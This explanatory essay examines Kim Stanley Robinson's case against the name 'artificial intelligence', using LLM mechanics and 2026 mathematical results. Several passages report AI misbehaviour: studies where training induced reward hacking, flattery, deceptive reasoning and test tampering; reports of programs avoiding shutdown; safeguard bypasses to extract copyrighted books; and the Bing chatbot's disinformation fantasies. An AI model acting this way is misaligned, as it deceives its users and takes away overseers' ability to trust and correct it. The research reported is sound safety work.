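# Kim Stanley Robinson's argument that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name

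## Robinson's fictional machine minds and the origin of the term

Kim Stanley Robinson is an American science fiction writer, the author of about twenty books. He became widely known in the 1990s for the Mars trilogy (*Red Mars*, *Green Mars* and *Blue Mars*), in which settlers spend two centuries making the planet habitable. *2312* (2012) takes place across a settled solar system and *Aurora* (2015) aboard a starship. He attended the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021 because of *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), his novel about governing the climate crisis. Talking computers appear often in his fiction. He argues that "artificial intelligence" is a public-relations name that hides what real software does and invites people to imagine a mind. He made that case in a 2024 interview with the journal *Nature*, almost seventy years after the name was coined.

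### Where the name came from

On August 31, 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, led the writing of the proposal, joined by Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals within the summer, which McCarthy later admitted was far too optimistic.

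The full proposal also contained a working definition, which Nilsson (2012) quotes in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. The task was to get a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. This standard concerns outward behaviour, so a machine could meet it without feeling anything, and whether it understood anything is a separate question. McCarthy was wary of anthropomorphism, which means treating non-human things as if they had human thoughts, feelings or wishes. According to Nilsson, McCarthy argued that programmers should not give robots emotions, or make them behave so that people would ascribe emotions to them.

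McCarthy's explanations of why he chose the phrase "artificial intelligence" varied over the years in how much planning they suggested. In *Oral History of John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2007), an interview with the computer scientist Nils Nilsson for the Computer History Museum, he made the choice sound almost accidental, saying "I had to call it something". He vaguely felt that he had heard the phrase before, but never managed to trace it.

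McCarthy (1988) described a more deliberate choice in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the draft of a lecture for the Kyoto Prize. He and Shannon had earlier collected papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. (Automata are abstract machines that move from state to state by fixed rules.) McCarthy had hoped for papers on intelligent machines, but too many contributors sent pure mathematics. He therefore wanted a "bold title" for the summer project, for its effect on the participants, and wrote that the name "nailed the flag to the mast".

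In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), a review of a book with that title, McCarthy recalled that he had also chosen the term "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with "cybernetics", the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. He thought its emphasis on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

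Plainer names than "artificial intelligence" were available. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to Dartmouth the work that McCarthy found most interesting, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. In the title of their 1956 paper on it, they called the program a "complex information processing system", and for some years they preferred "complex information processing" as the name for the research. Someone with Robinson's objection would have had much less reason to object to that phrase, because it leaves out the word "intelligence". Others used "machine intelligence", which keeps the disputed word.

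The history partly supports the charge that the name was public relations. McCarthy acknowledged choosing the words for their effect on an audience, but that audience was a handful of researchers whom he wanted to keep on the subject, and the Rockefeller money came to $7,500. Commercial publicity at first worked against AI. By McCarthy's account, IBM later shut down promising AI work partly for public relations reasons, because it wanted computers to be seen as "mere data processors".

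McCarthy's defence of the name also depends on its referring to a field of research. He acknowledged in 1988 that people had criticised it, but he thought it important that researchers should have to compare their current projects with the long-term goal, which he considered "probably far off". McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, still defined AI as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines". A field can reasonably take its name from a goal it has not yet achieved. Robinson's complaint is strongest when the name is applied to a finished product, because buyers may take it as a description of what the product contains.

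### How a large language model produces text

When most people say "AI" now, they mean large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. McCarthy expected a different kind of program. He considered logic the key to the subject and wanted programs that reason from explicit statements of fact. Language models descend from another item on the 1955 list, "neuron nets".

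First, software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. The model is a very long calculation on those numbers. The result depends on the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights start as random values, and the output is gibberish at first.

Training changes the weights. The developers run passages from the training data through the model, and at each point the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The training program looks up which token came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It then uses calculus to find which direction to nudge each weight to make the penalty smaller.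 Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

In an example with invented numbers, a model continues "The ship is going" with "home" at a probability of 0.50, "down" at 0.20 and "to" at 0.15, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.15. If the training passage continued with "down", the penalty is –ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Adjusting the weights to raise "down" to 0.22 reduces the penalty to about 1.51. The same adjustment slightly alters the probabilities in many other sentences, because they all depend on the same weights. This is why the weights are not a stored library of documents, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data word for word.

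Once training is over, there is no correct next word to look up. The software draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so in this example it would pick "home" about half the time. It adds "home" to the text and runs the whole calculation again on "The ship is going home". If a full stop now gets 0.60, the chance of ending up with exactly that sentence is 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.30. A long essay comes out of the same loop, repeated thousands of times. Developers can reduce the randomness until the likeliest token nearly always wins, or increase it. (Oddly enough, McCarthy and colleagues had guessed in 1955 that some controlled randomness is what separates creative thinking from the merely competent kind.)

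A model trained only in this way continues text rather than answering requests. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may produce three more requests, as if filling a page of a cookery forum. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses. They also have it generate several responses, get people or other models to score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by checking the answer. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now depend partly on what scored well as well as on what people wrote. Anyone who describes these systems as pure imitation has to account for that.

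### Pauline, the quantum computers and Ship

Robinson wrote about conversational computers decades before anyone could buy one. In early 2023 he told Joel McKinnon, host of the podcast *Seldon Crisis*, that he almost always names them Pauline, after a guiding spirit in a poem by Robert Browning. In *Red Mars*, Pauline is the program consulted by John Boone, the first man on Mars. In *2312*, Swan Er Hong, the heroine from Mercury, carries a quantum computer named Pauline inside her head. Robinson called these computers his "pseudo-sentience computers". He said he writes them as quirky characters and then has to ask himself whether a computer could really have thought of what he wrote.

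Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to do certain calculations much faster. In Lightspeed's *Kim Stanley Robinson* (2012), an interview about *2312*, Robinson gave the example of factoring a thousand-digit number, which would take an ordinary computer 100 billion years and a quantum computer about twenty minutes. This speedup made him wonder whether computers could run an economy without a market. In the novel, many of the space settlements belong to a vast network of cooperatives modelled on the Basque town of Mondragon, and fast computers help with the planning. He called this idea "very much a question rather than a statement".

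Robinson told McKinnon that *Aurora* was turning into a depressing sort of prison novel until he dreamed that the starship announced it needed to be the narrator. He threw out his drafts and rewrote everything except the first and last chapters from its point of view. In the story, the engineer Devi asks the ship's computer, known as Ship, to keep a summarised narrative of the voyage's significant events. Ship holds about two centuries of recordings from every room on board but has no means of sorting them. To decide what counts as significant, it has to work out what the people aboard consider significant, which it does partly by reading novels.

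Ship has to make a story out of raw recordings of a voyage on which it was also the vessel, with people to keep alive. The task superficially resembles a user typing a short request to a language model and getting a long answer, but a language model asked for a summary starts from text that somebody else has written.

Ship narrates as "we", a chorus of its many processes, and says "I" only at the very end, during the pass around the sun that destroys it. Robinson was pleased that McKinnon had noticed the change of pronoun, and said that very few readers had. McKinnon also protested that Robinson had created a conscious being and thrown it into the fire. Robinson said "let's say" that Ship was living, because of its autonomous functions and its consciousness, and he described the joy of writing a stream of consciousness for a mind "coming into being for the first time". He killed Ship because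 he wanted the surviving humans to be orphans on Earth, without the comfort of thinking Ship would sort things out for them.

Robinson can thus conceive of a conscious machine, at least in fiction. His remarks about real machines are mixed. In 2012 he told Lightspeed that people underestimate the brain and overestimate how far computers might have a will. He said that intention "will always stay with us" and that the machines would remain "search engines and adding machines". In 2023 he told McKinnon that *Aurora* pokes fun at the idea of an AI writing a novel, but that one might be able to, given enough processing power, a capacity to improve its own learning and good human guidance. He found that far more believable than people travelling to the stars, though this is a weak endorsement, since he wrote *Aurora* to show why they won't get there. Still, he does not seem to rule out that a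 machine could merit the word "intelligence".

### Before ChatGPT

Robinson was suspicious of public relations at least ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but his target then was the singularity, the prediction that machines will take off on their own and leave humanity behind. In a 2012 interview with Lightspeed, he dismissed it as "MIT-style public relations 'futurology'". As a science fiction writer, he found it a little offensive that people passed off a story as a forecast. He makes a similar accusation in his later argument about the name "artificial intelligence", but he did not object to the term in the 2012 interview.

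Robinson's comments around the publication of *Aurora* also contain no clear argument that "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name. In an interview that the art platform e-flux excerpted as *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, he began his reply to a question about artificial intelligence with "computer programs" and added that people would remain responsible for history. His choice of the plainer term may reflect a preference.

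In January 2021 he talked for two and a half hours with the host of the *Singularity Weblog*. The host's summary, Socrates (2021), lists "why AI is science and why it needs philosophy" among the topics but mentions no dispute over the name. All known instances of the complaint date from after ChatGPT's release, though an earlier one could still turn up in the conversation itself or in *Red Moon* (2018), which has an AI among its characters.

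Robinson did not object to the name "AI" at first. In the early 2023 interview he used it freely, while criticising several other names. He doubted that "psychohistory" was the right word for Isaac Asimov's fictional science of mass behaviour. He found "special drawing rights", the International Monetary Fund's term for its reserve asset, so vague that he had trouble remembering it. He also told the young writers of "solarpunk", a hopeful ecological kind of science fiction, to change the name because, he said, "punk" was a marketing device.

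## What Robinson said language models do

In February 2023 Microsoft was testing a chatbot built into Bing, its search engine. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", an idea from Jungian psychology. The chatbot produced fantasies about hacking and spreading disinformation, and wrote that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. According to the podcast directory Chartable, Robinson's interview on *Seldon Crisis* came out on February 28, less than two weeks after Roose's article.

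McKinnon brought up the Bing conversation and suggested that the program was mimicking people, as a very advanced kind of predictive text. Robinson agreed. He said that the program responds to a prompt by searching "a vast database of human stories and sentences" for similar-sounding things. It was "merely doing a file search" and quickly compiling the results into a "gooey amalgam", roughly the average of all the sentences it had seen. If it said that it would take over the world, "that's what it's been trained to want", he said, and then added, "It doesn't want it." Borrowing from *Hamlet*, he called the program a mirror held up to nature. He said it had no judgment and showed people their own thoughts in a degraded and simplistic form.

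Robinson was describing the programs of early 2023, and he allowed that they could become more sophisticated. He said more than once that he was impressed. He also thought an AI might one day write a novel, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the software could only ever look things up.

Robinson traced the chatbot's declaration of love to Lester del Rey and Isaac Asimov, and to a 1940s story about a robot wife. He probably meant del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", which appeared in 1938. In it, a household robot falls in love with one of the men who built her. She gets her ideas about love from romantic serials, which makes the story an even better precedent than Robinson suggested. But he could not trace the chatbot's words to particular passages, so this was a literary critic's guess about influence.

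Microsoft gave a different explanation that week, saying that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The company then limited conversations to five turns. If Microsoft was right, the model's replies reflected the tone of Roose's questions as well as the science fiction.

### File search and memory

A language model computes each token from its weights and has no files to open, so "file search" is the wrong description. The weights are also too small to contain most of the text the model was trained on. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The model's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, less than one four-hundredth as much. Ordinary compression can shrink English text several times over,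 but nowhere near 400 times.

The phrase fits one part of the Bing product better, because the chatbot could run a real web search. The software then added the results to the text the model was continuing. Many chatbots now do the same. This kind of search does little to explain why a chatbot would declare its love.

Models do memorise some texts. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models short passages from books and calculated the probability that they would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. For that probability to reach one half, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.986 on average, because 0.986 to the power of 50 is about 0.5. With a probability of 0.5 per token, the chance of an exact match would be less than one in a thousand trillion. They found that even the largest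 models had not memorised most of the books tested, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Commercial models can also reproduce books, despite safeguards against it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered more than 70% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. For a few famous books, the output can look very much like text retrieved from a file, even though the model still generates it one token at a time.

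Other research shows models working out an answer in stages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how patterns of activity corresponding to recognisable concepts affected one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This change should have made no difference if the model had looked up a sentence about Dallas. The researchers also found a more direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so association and intermediate reasoning both contributed to the answer.

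The same researchers found evidence of planning in rhymed verse. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens away.

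Gurnee and colleagues later studied how the same model determines where to break lines in fixed-width text (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). The model keeps a running estimate of the number of characters in the current line and compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. This evidence is still incomplete, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

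### Averaging and the mathematics of 2026

Robinson's word "averaging" has some basis in how models learn. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of different continuations in its data. But the model then draws one word from those probabilities rather than averaging the candidates. If a sentence could end with "home" or "down", the model picks one of them, and that word affects the text that follows.

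The description holds up rather well if taken loosely, as a complaint that the output is generic. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Different companies had built many of these models, so the sameness extended well beyond any one product.

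Mathematics is a harder test of Robinson's claim, because averaging many failed proofs does not produce a proof. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, and it runs in linear time, so doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers already had a linear-time algorithm that used randomness, and a deterministic one that missed linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Finding an algorithm that was both deterministic and linear-time had been a major open problem for decades.

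Khanna and his colleagues wrote that AI had "entirely generated" their main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, verified its work, then simplified and clarified it. A search of the existing literature would have found the two near misses, but blending them would not have produced the missing algorithm.

An earlier case gives a closer look at where the originality lay. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture, read the paper and sent her reactions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, his blog, published some of them. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely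 new bizarre code", one that was neither of the two standard codes in the field, the "long code" and the "short code". (A code here is a way of representing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can catch errors.)

Moshkovitz was much less impressed by the writing. She found that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, that its citations were often irrelevant, and that it referred to earlier work without explaining why that work applied. One might expect these faults from a program imitating the look of a mathematics paper. Robinson's phrase "gooey amalgam" is a fair description of the prose, but a poor one of the construction at the centre of the proof.

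Originality in these results often comes from combining known methods. On the same day as the spanning tree paper, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The permanent is a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, and Valiant conjectured that no formula-like procedure using only additions and multiplications can calculate it efficiently as the table grows. Both proofs first compress the problem and then use diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson called diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book". Human mathematicians also make most of their discoveries with existing methods, so the age of the method does not count against the result.

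The most famous mathematical result of 2026 involved much more human guidance. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude". Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

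The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and not a subtly different claim. Several separate programs checked the logic.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Alpöge said that he had started in an easier setting and steered the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He credited Claude with an important suggestion near the end of the argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because it took months of direction from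 an exceptional mathematician (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, 2026).

This makes the Riemann proof weaker evidence than the spanning tree algorithm of what a model can originate by itself. Marcus's point also does not apply to all the mathematics of that autumn. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI and science, summarised a report in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The report also quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The training data therefore clearly matters a great deal, but it contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, and averaging 50 years of number theory would not have produced one.

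In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) mocked "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models that dates from 2021. Robinson did not use that term with McKinnon, but the joke also works against "averaging". Checking probably helps explain the contrast between the metaphors about time and the proofs. Almost any metaphor will do, so a model usually produces the most common one. A proof has to work, and developers can train models on problems where a computer checks the answer, which rewards unusual ideas if they are correct.

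### Odd mistakes and the Turing test

Robinson expected AI systems to sound more and more like people while still making "odd mistakes". He was right about the mistakes. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents on satellite images from the past four decades, measured one odd kind, in which a model gets a question right on one run and wrong on another. Researchers ran each model three times on 226 questions. The six leading models were inconsistent in this way on 11 to 28 questions each, and GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, on 100. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, more than any other model. It was wrong all three times on 20 and inconsistent on 13, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have fixed most of its errors.

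Robinson was less successful in explaining the mistakes. He thought they would happen because the machines were repeating an amalgam of human stories, but that doesn't explain why a program would map a satellite image wrongly. In *EarthRecord*, the leading models were inconsistent on 13.7% of mapping questions, compared with 4.6% of questions they could answer by calculating from recorded data.

Robinson also expected the next generation of programs to pass the Turing test "for a while" and then, presumably, reveal that they were machines. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to judge a machine by whether its written conversation passes for a person's. Robinson called it "a very low bar", because people half believe that talking computers are thinking even when they know better.

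Two years later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. The first half of the forecast came true, though a little later than the next generation. Five minutes is too short to test the second half. The instruction's effect supports his view that the test is a low bar, because the same model passed or failed depending on how well it played a part.

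### The mirror and the dystopias

McKinnon suggested in the interview that the culture had unintentionally prompted AI to be dystopian. Robinson agreed, and guessed that a program looking for stories would find 1,000 dystopias for every utopia, or "maybe 100 to 1", but admitted he did not know. His estimate should be treated with care because he writes utopian fiction and seldom sees any by others. The exact ratio matters less than his proposed mechanism, in which a model asked what it wants draws on essays, warnings and science fiction about AI.

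Tice and colleagues (2026) have since tested something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each and varied how much text about AI behaviour the training data contained. For some models they added synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, and for others, documents in which AI systems behave well. They then measured how often each model favoured the harmful action in test scenarios. More text about misbehaving AI raised that rate, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. Further training to make the models into helpful assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

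An earlier experiment at Anthropic concerned reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. When the documents described Claude as a reward hacker, the trained models became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to tamper with the tests used to grade their code. Later training of the kind developers use for commercial models eliminated the worst of this behaviour.

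Both experiments support Robinson's claim that writing about machines affects how the machines behave. They are weaker evidence about the effect of novels, because the researchers wrote documents for the experiments and did not vary the amount of published science fiction in the training data. Many dystopias are also not about dangerous AI. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is one example, and nobody has shown that training a model on it makes the model more likely to misbehave.

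The comparison to a mirror also does not fully fit these results, because a mirror retains nothing of what it reflects, while these models acquired tendencies that carried over to new situations. Robinson's first phrase, "trained to want", describes this better than the correction he made a moment later. He may well be right that the Bing chatbot wanted nothing, if wanting involves feeling something. But a program can be disposed to choose a harmful action whether or not it feels anything, and developers can measure and change that disposition.

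Robinson told McKinnon that British science fiction writers, following Iain Banks and his Culture novels, were much more positive about thinking machines than American writers were. As an experiment, he suggested telling ChatGPT to base its answers entirely on *Interzone*, a British magazine, and to ignore the American magazines *Analog*, *Asimov's* and *Fantasy & Science Fiction*. "I bet people will run it someday", he said. That instruction would change only the prompt, and the weights would still reflect everything the model had learned from American fiction. A proper test would require training two models from scratch on different texts, which is roughly what Tice and colleagues did with their documents about good and bad AI.

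## The case against the name

On December 16, 2024, the journal *Nature* published an interview in which Robinson turned from how chatbots work to what the words "artificial intelligence" do to the people who hear them. The headline of Nature's *Sci-fi icon Kim Stanley Robinson* (2024) quotes him as saying "there's so much bad fiction about anthropomorphizing AI". The journal edited the conversation for length and clarity, so his exact phrasing should not carry much weight, but the argument is easy to set out in steps:

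1. "Artificial intelligence" is a public-relations name.
2. The word "intelligence" covers so much that it tells people very little about any particular program.
3. Together, the two words lead people to imagine that somebody has built a mind.
4. Plainer names would turn attention to what people use the software for.
5. A plainer name would therefore be better.

The word "intelligence" misleads because it is uninformative. It leaves people to fill in the details for themselves, and the most familiar example of intelligence is a human being.

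The public-relations charge adds fairly little to the argument, because the motive for choosing a name doesn't determine whether it is accurate. The argument depends much more on whether people who hear "artificial intelligence" imagine a mind, and whether they would stop if they heard a different name. These are psychological questions, and a novelist's sense of language is only weak evidence about them.

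### Three other names

Robinson suggested several replacements to *Nature*, including "extremely rapid computation", "assisted data analysis" and "cognitive prosthesis".

"Extremely rapid computation" is an accurate but incomplete description of a language model. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so Llama 3.1 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep, would take more than 4,400 years to do that many. But the model does the same amount of arithmetic at the same speed before training, when its output is gibberish. The name leaves out the learning that makes the output meaningful, and it would fit weather forecasting software or a video game equally well.

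"Assisted data analysis" implies a person with some data and a question. The name suits an ecologist sorting satellite images, but it fits badly when a parent asks for a bedtime story. It fits even worse when the software is an agent, a model set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools, because booking flights or rewriting a program involves more than analysis. "Assisted" also assumes that the human does the main part of the work, but with the spanning tree algorithm, the people were arguably the ones assisting.

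A "cognitive prosthesis" is a device that extends a person's thinking. The name makes the user the thinker and implies that the user may come to depend on the device. But a prosthesis serves the person who wears it. When a company uses software to rank job applicants, the software extends the manager's thinking, and the name leaves out the applicants, who have the most at stake. It also keeps the word "cognitive", which is hardly less mental than "intelligence", so some people might still think they are being offered an extra mind.

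Only "assisted data analysis" and "cognitive prosthesis" describe what the technology is used for, while "extremely rapid computation" describes how it works. None of these names could replace "AI" everywhere, though Robinson may not have intended that. He does not seem to have argued for them since, and he still used "AI" in interviews in 2025 and 2026.

### From the machine to the listener

In early 2023, Robinson attributed the Bing chatbot's alarming answers to the vast file of human stories he believed it contained. He said on Seldon Crisis that talking computers fool people "even when we know better", but he blamed the conversation itself rather than the name "artificial intelligence", which he was blaming by the end of 2024.

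The newer argument is stronger in that it does not depend on his description of the software. He was wrong about the file search, and models have since produced original proofs, but people could still be mistaken if they imagined a mind behind the proofs. However, the argument is harder to check than a claim about how a program works, which anyone can test by examining the program. It concerns how a word affects people, so it requires evidence about people, and Robinson offered little.

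In *On Science Fiction with Kim Stanley Robinson*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Where Shall We Meet, Robinson traced the mistake to fiction. He pointed to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order, and said that this story "has infected our minds". He advised listeners to treat every statement about AI as a science fiction story, partly a metaphor and partly a prediction, and to question it accordingly. Earlier, he had defined science fiction as any story set in the future, including stock market forecasts and the UN's population projections. That definition also covers his own prediction that artificial general intelligence, meaning software as capable as people in every area, "will not come true" by 2030.

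Robinson then said that present-day AI has no agency, but he also mentioned reports of programs that seemed to avoid instructions to shut down. He wondered whether these reports were true or a hallucination by humans, who are "constantly attributing agency because these sentences come out".

That remark is awkward for his case against the name. If people see a mind because the software writes fluent sentences, a new name would change little. A chatbot sold as "assisted data analysis" would still write "I think" and "I'm sorry". The remark also conflates whether a program wants to stay switched on with whether it altered the script that was supposed to switch it off. People may well be deluded about what the program wants, but they can check the computer's records to find out whether it altered the script, whatever the program is called.

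Robinson's latest known remarks on the subject come from Sustainability Now!'s *Speculations on Conjunctural Futures*, a radio interview dated August 30, 2026. He objected to "hallucinations", the usual word for false statements that a model produces. They are "simply mistakes", he said, and "fancy names" do not disguise the fact that the models are not sentient. "Hallucinations" is a better target than "AI" because it implies a faulty perception, which needs somebody to have it, and because a plain substitute exists. But "mistake" is less specific. It also covers a slip in arithmetic, whereas people generally use "hallucination" for an invented fact or source that the model presents as real.

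His account of the mechanism had improved by then. He described the models as producing the most likely next word, which is much closer to the truth than a file search, though it leaves out the later training. He admitted that they could do things that surprised him, and believed they had surprised their makers too. He also said they were "hitting their limits". OpenAI's mathematical results came out in October, and the spanning tree algorithm in November.

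In 2025 Robinson said that much of the talk about AI was hype because hype attracts investment, and that a proposal to get closer to artificial general intelligence could raise more money than one to save the biosphere. In August 2026 he called the boom a financial bubble and partly a "scam". Both remarks were about the industry's promises in general, but they help explain why he thinks the name is useful to the people who sell the software.

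### Geoengineering, abundance and blockchain

Robinson argues about names in many fields. In an interview with Sam Matey (2025), who writes a newsletter about environmental progress, he discussed "geoengineering", the usual word for deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. "I want to abandon that noun or always modify it", he said. He thought that in some circles the word now suggested wrongdoers trying to escape the consequences of earlier damage. People use it for planting forests, spreading reflective dust in the stratosphere, and pumping water out from under Antarctic glaciers to slow their slide into the sea, so somebody who fears the dust may reject the pumping without looking at it. Robinson wanted people to judge each method by its own merits and dangers.

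The same reasoning would make a good argument against the term "AI", perhaps a better one than Robinson gave *Nature*. People use the term for programs that play chess, filter spam, recognise faces and write essays, and evidence about one of these often says little about the others. The linguist Emily Bender says the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Robinson does not appear to have put it that way.

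Robinson preferred "climate repair" or "climate interventions" to "geoengineering". "Climate repair" is itself a persuasive name, because calling a scheme a repair assures people in advance that it will mend something. Yet in 2023 he had told McKinnon that "solar radiation management" was an attempt to describe bouncing sunlight away from the Earth so vaguely that nobody would be frightened. So Robinson objects to persuasive names only when he thinks they persuade people of the wrong thing.

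Robinson objected on similar grounds to "abundance", the title of a 2025 book by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson that calls for building more housing, clean energy and infrastructure. In another interview with Matey (2026), early in the year, he said that he did not mind the project but that "abundance" was the wrong word while people were going hungry in the richest country in the world. He preferred "adequacy", or "enough for all". Matey, who calls himself an Abundance Democrat, thought the word might win over voters who cared more about their electricity bills than about the biosphere. Robinson conceded that this might be true in American politics.

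When the conversation turned to housing, Matey argued for deregulation. Robinson preferred to call it "zoning reform", because changing a zoning code replaces one regulation with another. When Matey began to say "whatever you call it", Robinson replied, "It matters what you call it." But he also called big slogans "often dangerous" and wanted to get back to practical policies. By the end he had promised to try to be more generous about "abundance" and accepted that there could be "different brands for different purposes".

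Robinson has criticized one of his own word choices just as harshly. *The Ministry for the Future* includes a digital currency that rewards people for keeping carbon out of the atmosphere, which the novel links to blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. In the 2025 podcast he called using that word "a bad mistake". He wished he had written "digital" instead, because "blockchain" had drawn him into disputes about a technology on which he was no expert. He finds "blockchain" too specific and "intelligence" too broad, but he objects to both because of the associations they bring.

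Robinson sometimes broadens a word deliberately. He told Matey in 2026 that women's rights are "a geoengineering move", because they reduce population growth. That August, on Sustainability Now!, he described justice and equality as technologies, a kind of software for running a society. "I may have blown the word up, but I did it on purpose", he said. Stretching "technology" to include justice somewhat weakens his complaint that "intelligence" is too broad, although he is open about doing it.

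### Is "intelligence" too broad?

Researchers coined "artificial intelligence" when there was nothing to sell, so marketers did not invent it. This is the obvious historical objection to Robinson, but a name can acquire a commercial use later, and what it suggests to customers now does not depend on what it meant at Dartmouth in the 1950s.

Familiarity may not stop the name from misleading people, because they still call each other intelligent every day, which keeps the human meaning of "intelligence" familiar. The objection that people might get used to the name is a serious one, since words often lose their original associations. "Computer" was once a job title for a person who did calculations, and it no longer brings a person to mind. But it lost its human meaning because the job disappeared.

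A more technical objection is that "intelligence" can have an exact meaning. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. ("Agent" here means anything that acts and receives feedback, including a person.) They then turned it into a formula:

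Υ(π) = Σ 2^(–K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

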